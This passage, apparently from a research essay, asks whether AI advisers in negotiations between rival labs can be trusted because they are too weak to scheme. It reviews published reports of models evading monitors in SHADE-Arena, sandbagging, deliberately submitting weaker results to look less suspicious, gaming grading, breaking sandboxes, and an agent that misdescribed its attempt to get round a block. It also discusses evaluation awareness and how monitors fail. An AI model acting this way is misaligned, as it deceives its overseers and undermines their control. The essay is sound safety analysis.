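Using models from different companies halves the danger in the middle case, while truly independent advisers would almost eliminate it. Independent advisers would also disagree about 27 percent of the time, and each disagreement would prompt someone to look at the clause. With one shared model, the advice never differs, so the parties lose this warning sign and may take the agreement as confirmation.

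This is a problem for Goldhaber's hope of coordination through advisers that share their methods, because agreement among a hundred such advisers may be little better evidence than the opinion of one. The problem is clearest with a sealed mediator, since there is only one. The labs could still use the mediator to find a deal and then have separate advisers or lawyers check the text before anybody signs.

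### Is this only a matter of not being good enough yet?

In the exchange about Forethought's coordination tools, the respondent thought weaker forms of misalignment were much the same as systems not being good enough yet. If that is right, ordinary testing and correction should fix them.

It is right about errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose an adviser estimates a quantity, and each estimate equals the truth plus a constant bias b plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n independent estimates has a typical error of

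√(b² + σ²/n).

With σ = 10 and b = 5, a single estimate is typically off by about 11. Averaging 100 estimates reduces this to about 5.1, but no number of estimates from the same model will bring it below 5. To remove the bias, people first have to find it, using questions whose answers they know or swaps like the ones described above. They can correct sycophancy and favouritism between the labs this way. A bias in favour of the whole AI industry is harder to correct, because there may be no agreed answer to compare with.

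A developer who plants behaviour in an adviser can make b zero in nearly every test and large in the one negotiation that matters, so a good record is no evidence that nothing was planted. Prompt injection is also hard to fix in the ordinary way, because when somebody fixes one weakness, the people exploiting it will look for another. The comparison with systems that aren't good enough yet therefore applies only to failures that nobody is trying to cause.

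Some of the remaining failures, such as cheating, may also be signs of worse tendencies. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. Such tendencies matter less while the model is too weak to do much with them, and more if developers build its successors the same way.

Correcting an adviser's errors also takes time. The false police tip was a simple error in a transcript that Anthropic had kept, yet the company took ten weeks to find it. Two labs could negotiate and sign an agreement in less time, so they would need to review the adviser's work before signing.

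## When does growing capability end this kind of trust?

A language model doesn't become more capable by itself, but people seldom keep the same one for long. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of short reports on its models, has entries for four versions of the light Gemini Flash model, 3.5 to 3.8, dated between May 19 and September 2, 2026. If those dates are close to the release dates, a lab that always used the newest Flash would have changed advisers about every five weeks. Each version might be slightly better at both drafting a treaty and deceiving the people who read the draft. Lab A and Lab B would need to know after which upgrade they no longer have their reason to trust the adviser.

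### Google's official threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, includes a level meant to mark this point. It calls the level Stealth and Situational Awareness, after the two abilities DeepMind tested for its 2025 inability argument. A model reaches the level when it can discover and use enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that without extra precautions Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

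Under this wording, a model can reach the level because testers found that it could undermine human control, or only because they can no longer show that it couldn't. The level also requires less capability than DeepMind's 2025 argument, in which a model needed the stealth of the top 5 percent of people before it could cause severe harm. Here it only has to get around basic oversight. Google meant the level to catch harm that is significant but less than severe, so a model could reach it and still count as safe under DeepMind's argument.

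Google's policy relies on trust from inability when a model is below this level and all the others in the framework. The company accepts the risk of using such a model because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. Once a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from use by its own staff. Google can still release the model if precautions reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. But Google then needs a new reason to trust the model, based on the model's goals or the oversight around it.

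Some of Google's evidence about its Gemini 4 Argon model indicates how the model tends to behave, but doesn't show that it would fail if it tried to sabotage safety monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

The framework also includes a harmful manipulation level, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls this level exploratory and worries mainly about people misusing such a model. But a scheming adviser would need the same ability, and might need little else. Anyone who wants to trust an adviser because it is weak should test its ability to manipulate people as well as its stealth.

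### How Anthropic came to rely less on inability

Anthropic has published a series of reports on whether its models might sabotage the organisations that use them. Over ten months, as its models improved, it gave up most of its arguments that they were incapable of sabotage.

In its pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 probably had no stable dangerous goals, was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and could not reliably hide what it was doing, even when told to. There was plenty of evidence of weakness. Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. In Anthropic's tests with SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4 mentioned the side task whenever it reasoned in writing.

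Anthropic already expected that near-future models might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards. It also said that the report's conclusions did not extend to two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and that it had seen warning signs in their awareness of being tested. Haiku 4.5 was the company's smallest model, so someone looking for a weak adviser might pick it.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, makes two claims about the model's goals and then two about its inability: that it was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from testers, and that it would find it very difficult to carry out ambitious harmful plans under the existing safeguards. The test results were less reassuring than before. On SHADE-Arena, the model completed the side task unnoticed in 18 percent of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning. The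 model also did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that those tests could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. Anthropic described the result as a "gray zone".

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped relying on the argument that its model was generally incapable of causing serious harm. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines six ways in which Claude Mythos Preview might cause such harm. Anthropic thought the model might be able to perform every task they required, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. It kept only the arguments that the model could not perform these tasks secretly and reliably enough to succeed at the first attempt.

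The evidence for those two limits was mixed. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, the rate of unnoticed success rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to about 3.8 percent. (The 18 percent for Opus 4.6 was not restricted to runs with long reasoning, so the two figures don't show a decline.) A similar test showed no clear improvement, and Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic was moderately confident that its monitoring would catch complex covert actions. It could not rule out sandbagging on these tests but thought it unlikely. In one run of a different test, the model deliberately submitted a weaker result to look less suspicious.

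Anthropic also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and probably its riskiest. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Better goals reduced one source of risk, while greater ability and the wider use that came with it increased another.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The first of its eight claims is still an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. But Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that they do have such abilities, and the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow. If a model had harmful goals throughout its behaviour and nobody knew, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe,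 which is much less assurance than a user needs to trust a model regardless of its goals.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), the company's reason was greater general uncertainty about how its models behave in cybersecurity work. The same article describes a Mythos 5 agent that kept trying to reach a web page after the system had blocked it. In its written reasoning, the agent called the second attempt a harmless check, but Anthropic found from the model's internal processing that it was looking for a way round the restriction. Even one misleading description matters, because much of the evidence for inability comes from reading what models write while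 they reason.

Outsiders had little independent evidence about the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. A rival lab deciding whether to trust a shared Claude model would probably want better access.

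| Report | Models | What Anthropic thought they could not do, or probably could not | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Work reliably on long, complex tasks; hide what they were doing | Very low, not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hide bad goals from testers; carry out ambitious plans under existing safeguards | Very low, not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Perform complex covert tasks reliably | Very low, but higher than before |
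| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, Model 2 | Act covertly with much skill | Low |

The rating stayed at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. This large improvement in behaviour is welcome, but it isn't evidence that the more capable model was unable to break out.

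All these reports concern models that write code and act on a company's computers, so giving up the argument from incapacity there doesn't prove that the same model could mislead a minister. But the change was fast. The evidence about Opus 4 ends in August 2025, and less than eight months later Anthropic was no longer relying on its best model's general incapacity.

### When a model suspects a test

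In its February report, Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its assessments of alignment. If a model can tell tests from real use, it can behave well in the tests, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

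A rough calculation shows how much evidence testers could lose if a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model with bad goals would do something revealing in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected none of 100 tests, its chance of passing them all would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. If it suspected 96 of them, only the other four could expose it, and its chance would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The testers would then need about 2,500 tests to get as much evidence as 100 unsuspected ones would provide, and the extra tests would help only if they weren't all recognisable in the same way.

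This is a worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act on it. Anthropic tried to measure the effect in Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This is somewhat reassuring about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose hidden bad behaviour if it existed.

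All this affects evidence about a model's goals first, and trust based on inability depends less on such evidence. In a test like SHADE-Arena, the testers tell the model to try its best to deceive them, so it doesn't matter much whether the model knows it is being tested, provided it does try. But a model that recognises the test can more easily sandbag.

Evaluation awareness is a kind of situational awareness, one of the two abilities in DeepMind's argument. A model that considers whether it is being tested in 96 percent of cases has not shown that it can discover how its overseers work, which is closer to what DeepMind tested. But it is now harder to say that such a model lacks a basic understanding of its situation. Defenders of the argument would have to rely more on poor stealth, which is much the weaker of the argument's two parts when an adviser has a single reader.

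Anthropic's main remedy is to watch how models behave in real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. Its staff used Mythos Preview heavily every day. Negotiations between rival labs are too rare to provide comparable evidence, and the labs would want to keep them private. An adviser could also mistake real talks for a test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

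### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose testers could measure how far a model is below the scheming threshold. If the best current model would have to become four times as capable before harmful scheming was possible, how long would its successors take to get there?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a growth rate that people can use for a rough estimate. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the margin is a factor of m, it lasts

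3.6 × log₂(m) months.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a fourfold margin lasts two doublings, or 7.2 months. Each further doubling of the margin adds only 3.6 months, so an eightfold margin lasts 10.8 months. If time horizons doubled every five months instead, a fourfold margin would last ten months.

People would use up part of that time before they could rely on the model. The external review of DeepMind's inability argument took three months. At METR's rate, the best models become about 1.8 times as capable by this measure in that time, which shrinks a fourfold margin to about 2.2. Problems can also take a long time to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a test. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts,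 missed the incident. The company found it only in August, too late for the February report on Opus 4.6 to take it into account. In seven months, the measure grows by a factor of about 3.8, nearly the whole margin.

The conclusions of that February report could become outdated even sooner. Anthropic said they would come into doubt if a new model's reasoning improved by as much as the best models' reasoning had in three months of early 2025. Mythos Preview followed in April, with a bigger jump in capability than between earlier releases.

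However, time horizon does not measure scheming. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a model that can finish a day's programming may still be bad at keeping a secret. The abilities needed for concealment have grown unevenly. When Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could not write out their reasoning, each solved half of the maths problems that take a person about three minutes, even though Opus 4.6 was the more capable model overall. Mythos Preview was far more capable than either, but still did worse with the password.

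So the 7.2 months illustrate how short the margin could be and are not a forecast. The true margin could be longer if concealment improves slowly, or much shorter, because the ability to conceal may come from a detail of training as well as from general progress. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error let the software that scored the model see its written reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that looks good to a reader. Anthropic did not know whether this had happened, but thought the error might have improved the model's ability to keep secrets.

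The calculation also applies to a series of new models. A model that people keep unchanged does not lose its margin this way. The main danger for an unchanged model is that somebody finds a way to get more capability out of it.

### Why there is no single threshold

How much skill is too much depends greatly on whether a scheme needs one covert act or a long series of them. In its pilot report, Anthropic drew strong reassurance from Opus 4's weakness where a harmful plan would take long and reliable work, and less where one action might be enough.

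In the February report, Opus 4.6 acted unnoticed in 18 percent of SHADE-Arena runs, and Anthropic said a score above 60 percent would clearly be a reason for concern. The table assumes that each covert act succeeds independently at these rates and that a failure exposes the model. The last two rows add a second reviewer, who catches half of what the first one misses.

| | One covert act goes unnoticed | Four in a row go unnoticed |
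|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 18% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Success rate of 60% | 60% | 13% |
| 18%, with a second reviewer | 9% | 0.007% |
| 60%, with a second reviewer | 30% | 0.8% |

A model that succeeds at each covert act 18 percent of the time meets the limit of roughly 1 in 1,000, from the example that introduced trust from inability, if harm takes four such acts, but exceeds it by a factor of 180 if harm takes only one. Stealing a model's files from a well-defended company takes many steps, while recommending a bad clause to a busy official may take only one, so trust in an adviser may end at a much lower level of capability than trust in a programmer. The second reviewer raises that level, but not nearly enough when harm takes a single act.

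Scaffolding moves the threshold in the other direction. Anthropic once asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of software, and counted a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold but less than half that with its standard set-up, so only the new scaffold took it past the 300-fold mark. If Lab A and Lab B approved an adviser and an engineer later gave it a memory, a search tool and permission to call itself repeatedly, the labs' earlier test results would no longer apply.

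Trust also depends on the role the model is given. Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6 might distort decisions inside major governments by shaping what officials read. Its strongest reason for not worrying was that the model seemed to lack consistent bad goals. It also expected governments to adopt such models cautiously. It considered monitoring only a weak protection, because it sees little of how governments use Claude. Anthropic lists heavy reliance on a language model for high-stakes government decisions among the things that would put the whole report in doubt. A government that made such a model its main adviser on an AI treaty would be relying on it in this way.

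The weak-adviser proposal faces a serious difficulty at the level of Opus 4.6. For the use most like strategic advice, the developer relied mainly on evidence about the model's goals, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even people with good information may disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a different threshold, an early warning that AI systems are speeding up AI research. METR, which had access to extensive private data, agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the warning threshold. If experts can disagree about this after the fact, two rival labs probably won't agree on when their adviser became too capable.

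The scheming threshold is therefore better seen as a range. Testers can show that models at the bottom are incapable of even one useful covert act in their job. Models at the top could carry out a long covert plan despite good oversight. A model in between may be safe for one job but not for another, and changing its tools or the checks around it can change whether it is safe. Since nobody can measure a model's place in the range accurately, a cautious user would stop relying on a model's inability to scheme while it is still near the bottom.

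### The best models of December 2026

The strongest public models are now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. It is hard to be confident that these three are too weak to scheme, so they do not qualify as trusted models.

Astra, by contrast, showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, so it may well be more honest in its work than many weaker models. But a user who trusts Astra because of that record is relying on its good behaviour rather than its weakness.

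None of this means that these models are scheming. There are still some grounds for thinking that a long covert plan would fail under close supervision. Anthropic claimed in August that strong covert abilities are unlikely, and the claim covered models that were released or in internal use as recently as five months ago. It is weaker for models released since, and it did not cover a model that privately advises a head of government.

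Lab A could still have one of these models compare two drafts of an agreement and let a lawyer confirm each difference. The lab's protection would then come from the lawyer's check, which would work about as well for a strong model as for a weak one. If the lab asked the same model whether to accept Lab B's offer, the lab would have no comparable check, and it could no longer say that the model was too weak to mislead it on purpose.

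## Is any model both useful enough and weak enough, and for how long?

A weak adviser can help with a task only if the task's usefulness threshold is below the scheming threshold in the setting where people would use the adviser. A model between the two thresholds is capable enough to help but still too weak to do serious harm covertly. If the usefulness threshold is the higher one, nobody can rule out scheming by any model good enough to help.

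In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a similar gap, which he calls a sweet spot. It begins when AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety research, the forecasting of risks, or people's ability to hold back AI development, and ends when they could take power from humanity despite people's precautions. He thinks the dangerous abilities might arrive first, leaving no gap, or AI might improve so fast that it passes through the gap before people can use it.

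The upper limit on an adviser's capability is much lower than Carlsmith's, because a model far too weak to take over the world could still ruin an agreement with one misleading recommendation. So even if helping with coordination takes less capability than safety research, there may still be no model that is both useful enough and weak enough.

A model's capability also varies from task to task. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calls treating it as a single quantity an obvious oversimplification, though acceptable in a simple model. An adviser needs to be good at drafting and bad at covert persuasion, and a model can improve at one faster than at the other. People can widen the gap between the level at which a model becomes useful and the level at which it becomes dangerous by training a weak model for the particular task, or by improving oversight, which raises the second level.

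### The case against a gap for alignment research

*Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody will get AI systems smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel.

The argument starts from a scenario described by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which AI systems outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, and people let them do the work of making later systems safe. The series puts about 60 percent confidence in the claim that this much ability, combined with the speed and number of AI systems, could be enough to take over the world.

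The author is also over 90 percent confident that systems able to solve alignment would be able to wonder why they should. Any instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities, and a system that had to ask a person about each one would never finish anything, so a useful system has to be good at working out what competing aims imply. If a system with that skill spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems, it will probably notice that its own differ from what people wanted. Somewhat weaker systems might avoid the problem, but the author thinks that this range of capability would be small and hard to hit, and that AI companies would go straight past it.

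Greenblatt agreed with part of this. He did not claim that systems too weak to rebel could do all safety research, because systems that were handed all the work, including the decisions, would almost by definition be able to seize power. But he thought people could get a lot of useful work out of weaker systems while keeping them under control. He also thought it reasonably likely that the more capable systems would not scheme, either by default or because people had worked to prevent it.

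So the two sides largely agree that inability can't be the reason for trusting a system that does all of the alignment research. They disagree about how much partial help is worth and how likely capable systems are to have bad goals. The series' author doubts that partial progress on alignment makes a capable system much safer. Greenblatt replied that anyone who rejects his plan can still use AI labour to buy much more time, which is what a coordination aid is for.

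### Does coordination take less capability?

Carlsmith suggests that a model weak enough to trust might still be useful enough to help with coordination. One reason is that alignment research has to discover something nobody knows yet, whereas Lab A and Lab B may only need terms that both would accept if they saw them. Their managers can judge a draft themselves. People have also negotiated treaties before, so they can do the parts of the job that a weak model can't. In the trials on common ground, a specially trained model from 2022 was good enough to help with the wording.

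Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*. He had hoped that AI systems would become good enough at philosophy to guide people through the arrival of advanced AI, but thinks this may be too hard. Helping people arrange a pause might be significantly easier, because it is clearer what good strategy looks like, and because high-level strategy builds on simpler kinds that developers already know how to train. But as with philosophy, people rarely find out whether a strategic answer was right. Dai also warns that the plan could backfire, since a misaligned system with better strategic skills would find it easier to take over. His plan therefore relies on the system having good goals, and the weak-adviser proposal is meant to avoid that reliance.

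One reply to Dai argues that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world, so advice may not be what they lack. *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why advanced AI is likely to be lethal, makes a more general version of this objection, arguing that nobody has named an action that is weak enough to be safe, powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI, and impossible without AI. If a weak system could take such an action, people could probably take it already.

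This is a good objection to an adviser that contributes insight, but it has less force when the model does something people can't do, or can't do cheaply. A human mediator can't talk privately with 300 people in an afternoon, and can't erase Lab A's statements from memory if the talks fail. But if two labs could have hired a good human mediator and didn't, a machine's lower price may not change their minds. Anyone building an adviser for them should be able to name what it offers that a competent person doesn't.

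Negotiation is the hardest case for finding a model that is both useful enough and weak enough, because understanding what people want seems useful both for helping them and for manipulating them. However, current models seem much better at understanding what people want than at exploiting it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave negotiating models information about the other side's preferences. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often responded to what the other side valued without getting something they valued in return. When the researchers made them state what they wanted for each concession before every offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

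This is encouraging for the proposal. Lab A could use such a model to explain what Lab B probably cares about, with less worry that the model would use that understanding to make its own plans. But the experiment tested open bargaining, not deception, and Google DeepMind's hiring experiment showed that models can slant a decision without a sophisticated strategy.

It would help if developers could train the useful skills separately. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that this probably won't work for safety research, because the skills it needs overlap with those that speed up AI development. Its example is the instruction to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers but worked on many kinds of problem and helped inspire the training methods behind modern reasoning models. The author would reconsider if somebody showed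 that a narrow skill could be improved with a method that others couldn't use more widely.

The model behind the Habermas Machine may come close to being both useful enough and weak enough. It learned to predict which statements a group would endorse, and did so better than a newer general model. Learning to predict people's reactions to a statement is unlikely to make a model better at AI research, but it could quickly make it more persuasive, which is the more worrying side effect in an adviser.

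For wording a statement or comparing drafts, some models are probably both useful enough and weak enough, because people can check the result and weak models already do these tasks well. The same may be true for mediation within narrow limits. There is little reason to expect it for open advice on national strategy, which requires the most judgement and where a misleading adviser would face the fewest obstacles.

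### Help when it matters most

A participant in the online discussion of Forethought's coordination tools raised an objection about timing. Coordination tools become more valuable as AI development accelerates, and may become critical during an intelligence explosion. But by then the best models will be much stronger than the ones people can trust. The participant asked whether people would use Claude Opus 4.7 to coordinate when the best models were Opus 6, 7 or 8.

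The respondent thought this plausible. People could run the same tool on both old, cheap models and new ones, and investigate wherever the results differed. That would make it harder for misalignment in the newer models to do much damage. The respondent added that there would still be a problem if the newer models were badly misaligned and nobody was seriously looking for it.

In an invented example, two models each answer 200 yes-or-no questions about whether clauses in a draft match the agreed terms. The new model is right 98 percent of the time and the old one 90 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 23 questions (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6 percent), so people have to check only those clauses instead of all 200. If the new model also gives one deliberately false answer, there is a 90 percent chance that the old model contradicts it. A scheming model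 would not choose its false answer at random, so the real chance would be lower.

The method gets worse as the questions get harder for the old model. If the old model were only guessing, the two models would disagree on about 100 of the 200 questions, and the old model would contradict the false answer only half the time. So the method works best on questions the old model can answer reasonably well, and for many of those the labs could use the old model alone.

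The new model is more useful when an answer is harder to find than to check. It might propose a compromise that the old model would never have produced, and the old model could then check each clause against the new model's explanation of what it does. Comparing long strategy memos from the two models is much less useful, because the memos will differ in hundreds of ways even if both models are honest.

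The two models should also come from different developers, so that they are less likely to share mistakes. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* warns that every negotiation tool built on Claude will have Claude's faults by default, and an old Claude may have the same faults as a new one.

Old models could also create a new danger. In the discussion of Forethought's tools, the person who had raised the timing objection worried that smart, misaligned systems might find it easy to work with weaker, obedient ones. Putting weak models throughout the economy would then give the misaligned systems more to exploit, much as digital banking gave hackers more to attack. But the same commenter thought it was probably very good that primitive computers, rather than modern ones, control nuclear weapons. These examples suggest that a weak model that only compares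 documents is less risky than one that can make commitments on a lab's behalf.

### What an unchanged model keeps

If a lab keeps using the same model, with the same tools and the same limits on its use, its earlier test results still apply and each year of use adds to them. After 300 representative cases without a serious mistake, testers can be fairly confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below 1 percent. After 3,000, they can be fairly confident that it is below 0.1 percent. A lab that replaced its model every few weeks would have to start counting again each time.

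Goldhaber's reply to Dai gives a reason for this kind of patience. He expects strategic skill to improve largely as models become more capable in general, but shared trust takes separate work on validation, auditing and institutions, which won't happen by default. Rivals could spend several years doing that work on one old model, which might give them more reason to trust it than any newer one.

### What an unchanged model loses

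A trusted model's knowledge becomes outdated. The parties can give it new documents, but they can't easily replace all the assumptions it uses to interpret them. Suppose an old model learned that training runs below a certain size are harmless, and developers later find ways to build dangerous systems with a tenth of the computing power. The model might recommend a limit ten times too high and argue for it convincingly. The parties could tell the model about this change, but only if they realised it mattered.

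The labs may also lose access to the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retire it when few customers still pay for it, and a treaty might last much longer than the model stays in service. The parties could avoid this by choosing a model they can download, although anyone with a copy can also practise fooling it.

A third loss comes from rivals with better advisers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using a more or less capable model from the same developer changed a party's share of the gains from a deal by about 17 percentage points. Choosing a different company's best model changed it by 7 to 18 points. Patience mattered more, changing the share by about 35 points. A lab with a weak adviser could therefore make up for it if it can wait longer than its rival, but a lab that fears losing a race can't easily wait.

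The disadvantage of using a weaker model also depends on whether it is buying or selling. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that models' bargaining ability grew with their size, but that the choice of model mattered much more for the seller than for the buyer. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6 percentage points in how far they got the price down. In the experiments by Cosentino and colleagues, opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. People at Lab A can choose an opening offer themselves, so they could reduce the disadvantage of using a weaker model.

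These experiments were mostly about dividing a fixed gain, but the two labs also need to persuade governments and the public. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points out that AI companies will have the most computing power and the best models, including some they haven't released. If AI becomes good at lobbying, the companies will be better able than advocates of a pause to argue for what they want, which probably won't be a pause. A weak adviser can help two willing labs, but it may be badly outmatched if one powerful company opposes the agreement.

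Finally, an unchanged mediator becomes easier to manipulate. Impossibility theorems, such as one by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, show that a party will sometimes gain by lying to a mediator that tries to find every good deal. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that this might matter less in practice, because the theorems assume people calculate perfectly. Parties who can't work out when lying would help them may be more honest than the theorems imply.

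That protection depends on the parties having no better way to calculate. Once Lab A has a strong private adviser, it can work out which false claim would get it the best deal from the mediator, even though the mediator itself hasn't changed. Forethought's argument that small differences in timing matter when AI is improving fast also counts against relying on old models for long.

These losses affect some tasks more than others. An old model can still compare two treaty drafts after ten years if the language of treaties hasn't changed much, but it might be of little use as a negotiator against newer models within a year or two.

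### Will trusted models improve?

Labs may not have to keep exactly the same model. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, Greenblatt predicts that once AI poses a substantial risk to humanity's survival, the best trusted models will be a lot more capable than those available when he wrote, in May 2025. But he finds it plausible that they won't be, especially if AI develops quickly, because people may not find a way to be confident that stronger models aren't scheming.

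If trusted models stay near the level of May 2025, the existing trials are more relevant than they look, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash would be roughly the kind of model people would have to use in a crisis. Improving the tools around them would then be worthwhile even while far better models were on sale. Greenblatt similarly thinks that, in AI control, people should practise using the models they already have.

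He also expects future models of the same ability to cost much less to run. A facilitator that is too expensive to use with 100,000 people today might be affordable later. Lower costs would help with the many small interviews and comparisons that weak models do best, but not much with a single difficult judgement.

Greenblatt's actual prediction is better for usefulness, but it might not preserve this kind of trust. People could become confident in stronger models because oversight improves, which raises the scheming threshold, or because they find good evidence about the models' goals. In the second case the adviser would be stronger and perhaps safe, but its users would no longer rely on its weakness. Anthropic's retreat from general inability arguments suggests that newer models are already moving towards the second case.

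### When is the stronger adviser worth the risk?

Even when a strong adviser might be scheming, a lab could reasonably choose it if the likely benefit were large enough. An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a good deal is worth 1 to Lab A, and no deal is worth 0. A weak adviser gives the lab a 36 percent chance of a good deal. A strong adviser gives it a 45 percent chance if it doesn't scheme. With probability p it does scheme, and then the lab gets no good deal and suffers a loss of k. The strong adviser is better only if

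0.45(1 − p) − kp > 0.36, which means p < 0.09/(0.45 + k).

If the harm from scheming would equal the value of a good deal (k = 1), the strong adviser is better only if p is below 6.2 percent. If the harm would be ten times as large (k = 10), for example because Lab A signs a treaty that binds nobody else, p has to be below 0.9 percent.

As models improve, the benefit of the strong adviser will grow. The table shows the highest acceptable p if the weak adviser stays at 36 percent.

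| Chance of a good deal with an honest strong adviser | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| 72% | 21% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 32% | 5.8% |

Better advice can justify substantial risk when the possible loss is moderate. But when the possible loss is very large, an adviser with a 6 percent chance of scheming would be a bad choice, even if it guaranteed a good deal whenever it was honest.

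Researchers' estimates of the chance of scheming in much more capable systems are well above most of these limits. *How will we update about scheming?* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 25 percent for the first AI systems able to make the best human experts obsolete. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives about 15 percent for the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. These estimates aren't directly comparable with p, because a scheming system might leave this negotiation alone or fail to do any damage. If the chance of scheming is 15 percent, the strong adviser in the first row is still the better choice if a scheming system would do the damage less than about 41 percent of the time when k is 1, or less than about 6 percent when k is 10.

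Redwood Research recommends similar caution for the much larger job of handing nearly all decisions about AI risk to AI systems. It thinks this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Lab A could follow the same rule, using a strong adviser where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and a weak one where a bad recommendation could bind the lab for years.

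The example may also overstate the weak adviser's value. If the lab's managers would have a 36 percent chance of a good deal without any AI, the weak adviser adds nothing. It may also cause losses of its own. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that Lab B's stronger model fools it into recommending something as harmful as the scheming adviser would. With k = 10, the highest acceptable p for the strong adviser then rises from 0.9 to 2.8 percent. That 2 percent chance is likely to grow as rivals' models improve, even if the weak adviser never changes.

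## What could weak advisers be used to build while they can be trusted?

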